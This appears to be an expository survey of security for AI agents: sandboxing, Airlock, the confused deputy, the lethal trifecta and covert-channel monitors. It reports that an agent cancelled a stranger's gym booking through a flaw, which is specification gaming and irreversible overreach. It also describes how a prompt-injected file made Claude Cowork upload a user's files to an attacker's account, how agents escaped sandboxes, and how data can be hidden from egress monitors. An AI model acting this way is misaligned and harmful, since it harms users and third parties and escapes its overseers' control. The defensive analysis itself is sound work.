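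Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom cannot judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The first version ran the whole agent, including the agent loop, in a virtual machine with its own kernel, files and processes. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and a configuration folder, and credentials stayed on the host. Unlike in Claude Code, no component outside the virtual machine could exempt the agent from these limits.

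Saying that an agent runs in a virtual machine does not fully specify the isolation being assumed. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork. Two work outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent gained full control inside the machine. The other four rely on that kernel, so an agent with that control could disable them.

Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine to improve reliability, but left code execution inside. If the virtual machine fails, a loop on the host can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that the agent's code can reach.

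That is true of the code, but the loop now runs on the host, and it handles everything the model writes and everything the tools return. The virtual machine would no longer protect the host from a flaw in the loop, so the loop is now one of the trusted parts.

### Airlock and the hostile host

All of Anthropic's arrangements trust the host, but *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be malicious and may work with the agent. The paper, which states its assumptions in unusual detail, also assumes that the attacker controls the agent from the start or takes it over later. The attacker can then escape the agent's sandbox and run any code in its virtual machine, including in the kernel. The design responds to recent incidents in which agents got out of sandboxes, including during training at OpenAI.

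Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, both protected from the host by hardware. The supervisor checks the agent's requests, keeps the credentials and records what happens. The hardware also protects the supervisor from the agent. If the agent and supervisor shared one protected virtual machine, an agent that took over the kernel would also control the supervisor.

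The agent's virtual machine has only two devices for communicating with the outside, one for network connections and one for files. The supervising machine operates both. A network request goes through these steps:

1. The agent tries to open a connection, and a small process beside it, the broker, intercepts the call.
2. The broker forwards the request to the supervisor in the other virtual machine.
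3. The supervisor checks the request against the user's policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection itself and passes the data back and forth.
5. The agent has only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations.

A hostile agent can take over the broker, but doing so doesn't let it reach any new destinations, because the supervisor treats everything the broker sends as untrusted. Similarly, the supervising machine holds the agent's entire file system and checks each request it receives.

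Two virtual machines normally communicate through the host. To avoid this, Abdollahi and colleagues changed the firmware that manages protected virtual machines on Arm processors. The modified firmware gives the two machines a shared area of memory that the host cannot read, lets them signal each other directly, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change these rules once they are in place.

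The supervisor comes from OpenShell, a runtime that NVIDIA built to enforce policy outside the agent's process. OpenShell can run the agent and its supervisor in separate containers. Airlock replaces this separation with a hardware-backed one and can run existing agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, unmodified.

Abdollahi and colleagues give four guarantees:

- File and network requests through the two devices stay subject to the user's policy, even after the agent has taken over its virtual machine.
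- The agent cannot directly read the credentials in the supervising machine, which uses them only for requests that the policy allows.
- The host cannot read or alter what passes between the two machines, or impersonate either of them.
- The agent cannot block or change the audit log. If an attacker later takes over the supervising machine, the earlier entries remain intact.

Airlock's guarantees depend on the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervising machine, including its Linux kernel, the supervisor, the policy checks, the device software and the logging service. The firmware change adds only 629 lines of code, but the supervising machine contains much more code and must correctly handle anything a hostile kernel sends it. The guarantees also depend on the user choosing the right policy.

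The log needs an additional trusted party, an outside ledger that accepts new entries and never changes old ones. The supervisor holds back each new encrypted web connection until the ledger has stored a record of it, because nobody can undo a connection. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups proceed without waiting for the ledger, so an attacker who takes over the supervising machine could erase the last few seconds of those records.

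Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent and misuse of remote services that the policy permits. Protecting stored data against a host that tampers with the disk requires a further layer. Some covert channels between the agent and a colluding host remain. If an agent reached the network without going through the supervisor, it would still lack the user's credentials. This fallback does not protect files the agent was already allowed to read.

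Airlock can use a signed hardware report, called an attestation, to prove to an outside party which software started in the supervising machine. The report does not prove that the agent is honest or that the software has stayed uncompromised since it started.

The performance measurements are approximate. No commercial processor with Arm's protection features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that imitates those features in software. They expect real hardware to do better. Very short messages travelled slightly faster between the two machines than between two processes in a single machine, but bulk throughput was 51 to 70% lower. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%. The exception was small writes that a program forced to disk one at a time, where throughput fell by 35% and typical delays rose to two and a half times the baseline.

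The effect on whole tasks was smaller. The agent OpenClaw, using GPT-6.1 Sol, did 12 benchmark tasks six times in each setup. The average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local work took a third longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Turning on the audit log raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger.

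The 7% is the overhead of moving the supervisor into its own machine. The baseline already ran in a hardware-protected virtual machine, so the figure does not measure the overhead of switching from an ordinary container. The runs also varied by chance. On the disk-heavy tasks, Airlock finished 4% sooner, and the agent took fewer steps on average. Nobody checked whether the outputs were correct.

### What may fail before the guarantee does

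These designs are easier to compare by how much can go wrong before their guarantees fail. Approval prompts alone protect against a misbehaving model only if the user notices the problem and refuses. The first row below adds one failure to this case, and each later row adds another to those above it.

| What may fail | Example | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Sandlock | The host's kernel, Sandlock's own supervisor, the software that runs the agent |
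| Also the sandbox software beside the agent | OpenShell in two containers, for network access | The kernel that both containers share, the container software, the supervisor |
| Also the operating system the agent runs on | SideKernel | The virtual machine monitor, the host's operating system |
| Also the host's operating system and hypervisor | Airlock | The processor, the firmware, the whole supervising machine |

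Every row includes the assumptions that the processor works and that someone has chosen a suitable policy. The rows are ordered only by how hard each boundary is to break, and a boundary that is hard to break may still let the agent do a great deal. For example, SideKernel is below Sandlock in the table even though SideKernel's network control is much cruder.

Each row lists more failures than the one before, but it can also add a trusted part. Unlike SideKernel, Airlock does not need an honest host, but it relies on firmware that SideKernel does not use. A flaw in that firmware could break Airlock and leave SideKernel unaffected. Neither design is stronger by the strict test, which requires the stronger design to withstand everything the other does. The argument for Airlock is that its firmware and the interface it exposes to the agent are small, so a capable attacker has fewer places to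 look for a flaw than in a whole host operating system.

Moving the checks to separate hardware would go further. NVIDIA offers a version of its agent platform that enforces policy on the BlueField-4, a separate network processor, and Abdollahi and colleagues suggest a similar move for Airlock. This almost physically isolates the component that does the checking, though the agent still shares a machine with other software.

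A threat model can also keep the same list of failures but trust less of the system. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system designed for the case where an attacker may already be running any code inside the agent's process. The agent has no general way to open files, make network connections or start programs. It must declare in advance what its task needs, and the system gives it only the matching operations, such as fetching one type of data from a named service.

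Zhao and colleagues trust the hardware's isolation, the cryptography, the people and systems that supply the policy, and a kernel meant to be small enough to verify or audit closely. Removing general access such as a shell makes AgenticOS less compatible with today's coding agents, which rely on one.

### What isolation costs

Anthropic saw approval fatigue among Claude Code's users, who accepted roughly 93% of permission requests, and this fatigue is a large part of the case for isolation. In the company's internal use, sandboxing the shell cut the number of requests by 84%. Fewer interruptions may leave people more attentive to the remaining requests, but the figure does not measure whether users became better at refusing dangerous ones.

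Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. To supervise this way, users must notice when a task is going wrong, which gets harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups.

Another option is to have a classifier approve actions. The one in Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic does not count the classifier as isolation. The classifier controls whether an action runs, whereas a sandbox limits what the action can reach.

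Isolation can also hide the agent from the people responsible for it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so all of the agent's work looked like one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

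Airlock avoids part of the problem by recording activity at the boundary, which every file and network request must cross. Its log still doesn't fully show what the agent computes inside the virtual machine. SideKernel puts a stronger boundary around the agent, but it has no logging of its own yet, so its users have less information about what the agent does inside that boundary.

Sandboxes also take effort to use. In Prasakis's survey of 80 respondents, 26 of the 68 who used coding agents currently ran them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 never had. Among those who never had, 21 had not considered it and 11 did not know of a good option. Six of the seven who had stopped felt that the security benefit was not worth the effort.

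Among the 33 people with experience of sandboxes, the most common complaints were about networking, rebuilding their setup from scratch, and sharing files with the host. SideKernel shares folders and forwards ports automatically to address these complaints. Both features are also on its list of accepted risks, so some of the weakness in its south boundary comes from features meant to make people willing to use it.

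The survey is too weak to support a precise figure. Respondents were recruited informally, not at random, and even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Prasakis, who develops SideKernel, wrote the questions, and most of them offered ready-made answers. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis suspects that real adoption is considerably lower than 38%.

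But the wording may make the figure too low. Seven of the people who said they had "never" used an isolated environment also said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient. If those sandboxes were switched on and counted as isolated environments, the figure would rise to nearly half.

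## Attacks that need no escape

Even when the boundary around an agent works exactly as designed, the agent can still use whatever the boundary lets through for its task. For the coding agent in its container, this includes the project folder, the access token and two network addresses. An attacker who wants the project's files does not need a kernel flaw if the agent will send them to one of those addresses.

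Better isolation does little to stop these attacks, because they depend on how much the agent is allowed to do with its access and whose instructions it is following. Even Airlock's threat model excludes misuse of permitted services.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program led into using its authority on someone else's behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident roughly eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

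Tymshare's customers used a compiler that collected statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

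Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company later gave the compiler the extra permission.

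In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare first added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer who has no right to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it, so the compiler never has to judge whether the request is proper. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of a program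 free of confused-deputy attacks.

Assigning the right authority is harder in an AI agent than in a compiler. Tymshare's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In the agent loop, the user's request and a stranger's web page end up in the same list of messages. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight it deserves. A tool call may result from the user's request, the web page or both. Capabilities can still limit which objects the agent can touch, but they do not establish on whose behalf it is acting.

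### Files sent to an approved address

Claude Cowork sends the network traffic from its virtual machine through a proxy with a list of permitted addresses. The list has to include Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. An outside party reported to Anthropic that access to the API was enough to steal a user's files.

A malicious file in the folder that the user had shared contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage using that key. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's storage was on its list of allowed destinations, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic judged that the sandbox had worked perfectly.

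Like Hardy's compiler, the agent drew on authority from two sources. The user had allowed it to read the folder, and the attacker's key allowed it to write to the attacker's account. Each action was authorized on its own, and to Anthropic's servers the upload looked like any other customer's request.

Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that the agent, and anyone who steers it, can use every function reachable at that address. The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *D* be the permitted addresses, *F*(*d*) the functions that the service at address *d* offers, and *K*(*d*) the credentials it accepts. The person who writes the list chooses *D*, but what the list permits is

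{(*d*, *f*, *k*) : *d* ∈ *D*, *f* ∈ *F*(*d*), *k* ∈ *K*(*d*)}.

The company that runs the service chooses *F* and *K* and can add to either after the user approves the address. A capability in Hardy's sense would be much narrower, since it refers to one object.

The repair reduces *K* for Anthropic's address to a single credential. A second proxy intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks certain request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content, which shrinks *F*. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because software there can identify the requests that belong to the Cowork session. The location is probably a weakness, because an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the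 proxy.

A boundary that filters only by address could not have stopped this theft without also stopping the product from working. In the phishing exercise, by contrast, the stolen credentials were bound for an unapproved address. Rules about a request's method and path, such as those in *Sandlock*, would have worked only if Cowork itself never needed to upload files. The boundary that did work checks whose account a request is for, which makes it a check on authority.

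Some approved services also relay traffic to other sites. CoSAI describes tests on nine frontier models in which agents could connect only to the model provider's API, but some reached outside sites through the API's web retrieval and search functions. CoSAI therefore advises operators to treat even the connection to the model as a possible way out.

Finding such a theft afterwards is difficult, because according to Anthropic the log shows only a successful, authorised API call.

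The coding agent's container has the same weakness, since the agent could upload files to an attacker's account at the model provider without violating the container's guarantee. Moving the token to the outside proxy would help only if the proxy also removed any other credential the agent put in the request. The package mirror also needs checking, because the agent could leave stolen files there if it accepts uploads.

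### A stranger's place on the waiting list

An agent cancelled a stranger's place at a gym without any attacker steering it. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent had already found a flaw in the booking system and used it to book its user into classes months beyond the normal limit. When the user then asked it to move him up a waiting list, the agent removed the person who was first in line.

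CoSAI calls the cancellation unprompted, but this is true only of the method. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the national cyber security agency, states more exactly that the agent achieved what the user had requested, but in a way that the user had not explicitly approved and that the agent could not reverse. ASD classes this as specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of an objective in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted.

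CoSAI uses the case to distinguish containment, which determines which resources an agent can reach, from authorisation, which determines what it may do with them and on whose behalf. At the gym, tighter containment could have prevented the harm only by blocking the booking system's address, which would also have blocked the task. Blocking all cancellations would also have prevented the harm, but then the agent could not have cancelled its user's own classes.

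The gym's server should have checked whose reservation the agent was cancelling. In Hardy's terms, the server was a confused deputy, because it had authority over every customer's reservations and used it for a customer who named someone else's. The agent played the role of the customer in Hardy's example who typed the name of the billing file. An ordinary ownership check on the server would have stopped the agent and any person who found the same flaw.

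Users cannot repair other people's websites, so they need their own protection. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, describes one option, which it calls a sealed tool. The agent picks an operation from a fixed set and fills in its parameters, and a separate program builds the request, adds the credential and sends it. A sealed cancellation tool that accepted only the user's own bookings could not have cancelled a stranger's booking. A sealed upload tool would also have stopped the Cowork theft, because the agent could not have put a different key into a request built by the separate program.

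The drawback is that somebody has to define every operation in advance, and the agent can no longer explore an unfamiliar service. That is probably a good trade for a company's payment system. It is less attractive for a personal assistant that deals with whatever website its user mentions, because few people would write tool definitions for every site they use.

ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review their actions, particularly when those actions may affect other people. In the gym case, review might have worked if the user could see from the approval request that a stranger would lose a place. The user would have learned very little from a prompt that showed only a call to the cancellation function.

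The same distinction applies to files. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The agent can reach the folder in all three modes, but the mode determines what damage it can do there.

### Acceptable calls in a harmful order

Harm can also occur without an attacker or a faulty service. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, describes a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an existing one, then asks it to publish the new project on the code-sharing site GitHub. The configuration file contains a private API key, so publishing the project makes the key public. Adam and colleagues observed this with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku.

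Each tool did what it was supposed to do, and the user had asked for both steps. A monitor that applies a test *p* to one call at a time lets the session through if

*p*(*x*₁) ∧ *p*(*x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *p*(*x*ₙ)

is true. Here copying a file passes and publishing a project passes. The harm belongs to the sequence, since publishing first and copying afterwards would have leaked nothing.

A boundary that denied the agent access to either the old project or GitHub would have prevented this, but the user wanted the agent to use both. Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed policy can catch such cases only through a blanket restriction, such as a sandbox with no network, which users are sure to disable quickly. They propose giving each tool call its own limits, suited to the context, and analysing the tool's code to check that it respects them. However, their design assumes that a suitable policy already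 exists, so somebody or something still has to work out that the new project contains a key. Information-flow rules address that problem more directly by labelling the key and everything derived from it.

A cruder solution is to scan outgoing data for strings that look like credentials, as McKerchar recommends. Scanning could well have caught the configuration file, because nobody was trying to hide the key, but it works much less well against an attacker. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, planted instructions that told an agent built on GPT-4o to disguise a secret before sending it. The secret leaked in 56.7% of runs without a filter, and in 50% with a filter that looked for the exact secret. An improved filter that undid the disguises its designers had anticipated stopped all of those leaks, but it missed every attempt that used a disguise they had held back. The value of a scanner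 therefore depends on whether the threat model includes an attacker or only a careless agent.

Sometimes the material contains no secret to scan for. The threat catalogue *MCP-38* (2026) includes cases where an agent combines harmless pieces of information into something sensitive, such as a person's name, location and schedule, each taken from a different source. Labelling each source would not prevent this unless a rule also covered the combination.

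An agent with tools on two networks also weakens the separation between them, because it connects them even if nothing else does. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects one agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer-support system. An instruction planted in any of these systems could then make the agent extract data from all of them.

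The second half of a harmful sequence may also happen outside the agent. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that several popular coding agents could get past their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs outside would later run, load or treat as safe. The sandboxes' security depended on the false assumption that a file written inside the boundary stays harmless when something outside reads it.

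### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. To steal data, an attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by sending the private data to the attacker over the outside channel.

A single product can contain all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official tool server for agents, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that others can see. Email access alone comes close, because an attacker can write to the user. Vendors have usually fixed such products by closing the route through which data left. That does not help people who combine tools themselves, since no vendor is responsible for the combination.

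An agent usually gains the abilities to take in outside content, read private data and send data out by combining tools from several servers. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public tool servers for any that provided one of these abilities in a way an attacker could exploit. They found at least one such tool on 370 servers (27.2%), but only two servers offered all three abilities. A reviewer who inspected servers one at a time would therefore have found almost none that was dangerous by itself. However, 128 servers offered the first ability, 155 the second and 96 the third, which gives about 1.9 million ways to choose one server for each.

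Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains of three tools, nine of them by random pairing across servers. Their attacker could plant text where the agent would read it and could receive data at an address, but could not compromise the model, the agent software or any server. The theft succeeded at least once with nine of the ten chains, and in 36 of the 100 trials. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rate may be different now. The structure of the problem doesn't depend on the model, though, because Zhao and colleagues assumed that each component was secure on its own.

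### What it costs to remove a part

Removing any one of the three parts stops the attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this by recommending that an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in a session. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing anything as well as communicating. Meta illustrates the options with an agent that manages a person's email.

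| Part removed | Change to the email agent | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads messages only from trusted senders | Help with everyone else's mail |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without sensitive data | Any use of the real inbox |
| Free outside communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

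An agent may also change its configuration partway through. It could start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. Meta accepts that some useful agents do not fit the rule, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

Each removal is less complete than the table suggests. A trusted sender can forward a stranger's text, as the employee in the phishing exercise did with an attacker's prompt. The developer cannot cut off all of the coding agent's outside communication, because the harness has to reach the model. They could allow only vetted packages and keep passwords out of the project folder, but the code itself may be private, and the agent has to read it.

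The Rule of Two also addresses only hostile text. Meta states that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The agent that published the API key had private data and a way to send it out, but the requests came from its user and the example involves no untrusted content, so the agent could have satisfied the rule and still leaked the key.

Rahman and Kim tested two of the remedies and measured their drawbacks. They gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, a made-up secret and tools that only recorded what the agent tried to send. In one design, a planner makes the tool calls and never sees the web page, while a separate reader summarises the page and never holds the secret. None of 80 attacks worked against this design, while 21.2% worked against the same model without a defence. The agent still produced a good summary in nine runs out of ten.

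That task was easy because the planner could decide what to do without knowing what the page contained. A coding agent often has to read a bug report before it can tell which file to change. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL, the fuller design they took the idea from, loses considerably more usefulness on tasks like this. According to McKerchar, no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or similar designs, and pilot projects had failed because their restrictions made the agents ineffective.

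McKerchar also cautions that the best-known examples of these thefts are still research demonstrations. But there are signs of real attempts. A Google study from April 2026 found malicious instructions planted in public web pages, with 32% more such attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Rahman and Kim's other remedy was a closed list of destinations. It stopped every leak regardless of wording or disguise, but it also blocked legitimate traffic to any host not on the list. They do not estimate how often real tasks can work with such a list. Their experiment also treated anything sent to the one trusted host as safe, but in Cowork the trusted host was Anthropic's API, where the attacker had an account.

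## Information that leaks past a boundary that holds

In the theft from Claude Cowork, the files went out over a connection that the policy allowed. Information can also leave through things that nobody listed as connections, such as the size of a bill or the time a program takes to finish. A sandbox can enforce all its rules about files and network addresses and still leak in these ways.

### The confinement problem

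*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. The service has to read that data to do its work, though the operating system can stop it from reading anything else. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing the data to the service's owner. If the service does its job badly, the customer can see the wrong results and complain, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

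Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels use anything the operating system keeps that the service can change and an outsider can read. Files are the obvious case, but so is the lock that stops two programs from using one file at once.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to see.
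- Covert channels use effects that nobody designed to carry information, such as how much the service slows down other programs.

Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers now call both storage and timing channels "covert" and treat the misuse of legitimate channels as information hiding. Some papers on AI agents also use "covert channel" for data hidden in a permitted message.

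Millen first heard of these channels just after proving that an experimental kernel obeyed a standard model of access control. The kernel's designer then explained that a process with access to secrets could signal to a process without access by using up their shared disk quota. The proof was correct, but the access rules did not cover the quota.

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. A more usable rule lets the program call trusted programs and confines everything else it calls. The customer must also determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, for example by working out the bill in advance. The operating system then enforces these choices, if necessary by slowing the program down.

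This could work for a service whose output follows a published specification. It does not transfer well to an agent, because people use agents to decide what to write and do, and would have little need for one if they could specify every message in advance.

### Covert channels and side channels

A covert channel needs a sender that signals deliberately, whereas a side channel needs only an observer, who learns something from the normal effects of a program that was not written to leak information. The classic example is encryption software, whose running time can depend on the key. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes ways to strengthen a defence against prompt injection, cites Kocher's finding that timing differences of less than a millisecond can reveal keys for the RSA cipher.

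Why an agent does harm matters little for limits on which files and addresses it can reach, but it matters a lot for covert channels. A fallible agent may paste a password into a log, but it has no reason to disguise the password, and nobody is waiting to decode it. A malicious agent, or one following an attacker's instructions, can choose a secret, hide it and send it to someone who knows how to read it. Side channels need no cooperation from the agent, so they can expose a fallible agent's data too.

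Even with a malicious agent, covert channels matter only once easier ways to leak data are blocked. Gligor (1993) makes this point in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* about systems that let users share their own files as they like. On such a system, a Trojan horse (a program with a hidden malicious function) can release a user's data through ordinary requests, so it gains nothing from a covert channel. Covert channel analysis becomes worthwhile when the system enforces a policy meant to confine such programs.

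### Why some leakage always remains

Metere (2026) acknowledges in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that an agent can always leak one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, by choosing whether to send a message. If the agent's choice depends on a secret, anyone who can see whether the message arrived learns something about the secret.

The designer could remove that bit only by making sending independent of everything the agent knows. The agent would have to send nothing, or send the same message at the same times whatever happened, and in either case it couldn't report a result.

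The contents of a message raise the same difficulty. A useful summary of a bug has to depend on the code the agent read. If *N* summaries are acceptable, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ *N* bits. With 1,024 acceptable summaries, that is up to 10 bits, and a reader who checks each summary for accuracy will find nothing wrong.

Failures can leak information in a similar way. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, an error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition leaks one bit each time the program runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had to address this problem for their system, TACIT. The agent in TACIT writes its actions as Scala code, and the compiler rejects code that could pass classified data to a file or the network. The threat model allows for a cloud-hosted model that cooperates fully with an attacker.

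The compiler still cannot rule out every error, because a program may run out of memory or divide by zero. TACIT therefore catches errors at runtime and turns them into ordinary values, which it can keep classified like the data that caused them.

### Capacity

Lampson suggested a cheaper alternative to closing every covert channel, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, measured in bits per second or bits per message. Metere estimates it by sending random bits *X* through a channel, recording the bits *Y* that the receiver recovers, and calculating their mutual information:

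*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of sent and received bits. The result is 0 if the received bits are unrelated to the sent ones and 1 if they always match.

If noise affects both values equally and the receiver is right 75% of the time, each use of the channel carries about 0.19 bits. A 512-bit key would then need about 2,700 uses, instead of 512 without noise. Noise slows a leak but doesn't stop it. Lampson noted that suitable coding can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

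For a secret of *S* bits and a channel that carries *C* bits per second, the time needed is at least

*t* = *S* / *C*.

The rates in the table below come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the "Orange Book", the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers. The guideline classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It classes rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to audit channels that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

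| Capacity | Time to leak a 512-bit key | Time to leak a megabyte of source code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 5 seconds | 22 hours |
| 1 bit per second | 8.5 minutes | 93 days |
| 1 bit per 10 seconds | 85 minutes | 2.5 years |

A cap on the leak rate that makes it impractical to steal a whole project may do very little to protect a key. Millen made this objection to the Orange Book's figures, asking how long a 512-bit key would stay secret even at one bit per second. Millen added that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable.

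The cap should therefore depend on the smallest valuable secret inside the boundary and on how long it stays useful. At 1 bit per 10 seconds, a channel carries 360 bits in an hour. If the operator replaces a random 512-bit key every hour, at least 152 bits are still unknown when the key expires, which is far too many to guess.

An agent can leak a secret even if the only remaining signal is whether it sends a message. With one opportunity a minute, it can leak a 512-bit key in 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours. Capping each agent's capacity is not enough when many agents can reach the same secret, because their capacities add up.

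Reducing how much information can leak usually slows the system. Millen describes an operating system with an adjustable delay on every system call. An administrator could increase the delay until the leakage was as low as desired, but this also slowed legitimate programs.

### A monitor for outgoing messages

Metere's May 2026 paper applies the idea of capacity to what agents send. Address filters check where a message is going, and scanners check whether it contains a recognisable secret. Neither detects data hidden in an ordinary-looking message to an approved address.

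The threat model assumes that an attacker has already compromised the agent, for example through a malicious tool or a planted instruction. The attacker knows how the defence works and controls what the agent tries to send and when. The attacker does not control the monitor or its settings, the software that hosts the agent, or the programs that the operator trusts to produce images and sound. The goal of the defence is to make leakage too slow to be useful and to measure how much remains.

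The monitor covers information hidden in the characters, layout, ordering and wording of text, in images and sound, and in the timing and size of messages. Metere calls timing and size "side channels" even when the agent varies them on purpose, though the usual term in that case is "covert channels".

All outgoing text passes through one checkpoint with a series of stages. Some stages look for suspicious content, some rewrite the text to destroy hidden data, and others limit how much the agent can send and when. The monitor also gives each destination a budget of suspected hidden bits, which refills at a fixed rate. When a destination's budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to it.

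Metere avoided relying on detection because the best methods of hiding information are undetectable by design. A stage that reduces many wordings to one standard wording removes any information hidden in the choice of words, even if no one noticed it.

To test the monitor, Metere built 15 working senders with matching receivers. The text tests ran each channel 20 times under each of two settings. The default setting makes only changes that leave the visible message the same for a human reader, and blocks messages that clearly contain credentials. It removed data hidden in invisible or look-alike characters and in the order of fields. Spacing, punctuation, word choice and blocks of encoded data still carried everything the sender put into them, although the monitor flagged every attempt. The default setting reduced capacity by 60.2% on average, and enforcing every stage reduced it by 100%.

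In the tests on images and sound, without the defence, the receivers recovered at least 99% of the data hidden in fine detail or inaudible tones. With it, they recovered between 50 and 53%, about what guessing would achieve. Rounding the times at which messages were sent still left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Sending messages at a constant rate closed it, but the delay would be noticeable in a conversation.

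One tested channel, the average brightness of an image, remained open because making every image equally bright would ruin them. The monitor limits this channel to 3 bits per image by default, so leaking a 512-bit key would take 171 images. Metere also acknowledges that the default image setting does not remove data hidden in coarser detail, because removing it would start to make the images look worse.

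The result of zero applies only to the encodings that Metere tried, and Metere's company makes the software. Rewriting a message while preserving its meaning also cannot remove information carried by the meaning, such as the agent's choice of which true facts to report.

The stricter stages may also damage legitimate messages, such as the long blocks of code and deliberately formatted tables that Metere mentions. Those stages therefore begin by only logging what they would have changed. A coding agent would run into this problem constantly, since much of what it sends is code.

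### What a refusal reveals

When a reference monitor refuses an action, the refusal itself can reveal protected information. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) gives the example of an agent that follows a planted instruction and tries to read a sensitive file. The monitor refuses, so the agent receives nothing from the file. But if the reply is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists and can mention this in an ordinary email. A defence that tracks how data moves does not detect the leak, because nothing in the email came from the file.

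Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering. In its simplest form, the agent passes on what it learned from one refusal. It can also make many attempts to learn what exists and what the monitor protects, or pass the result through a harmless tool to hide its source. One refusal may reveal little, but *n* yes-or-no answers can carry up to *n* bits, so 20 of them can distinguish about a million possibilities.

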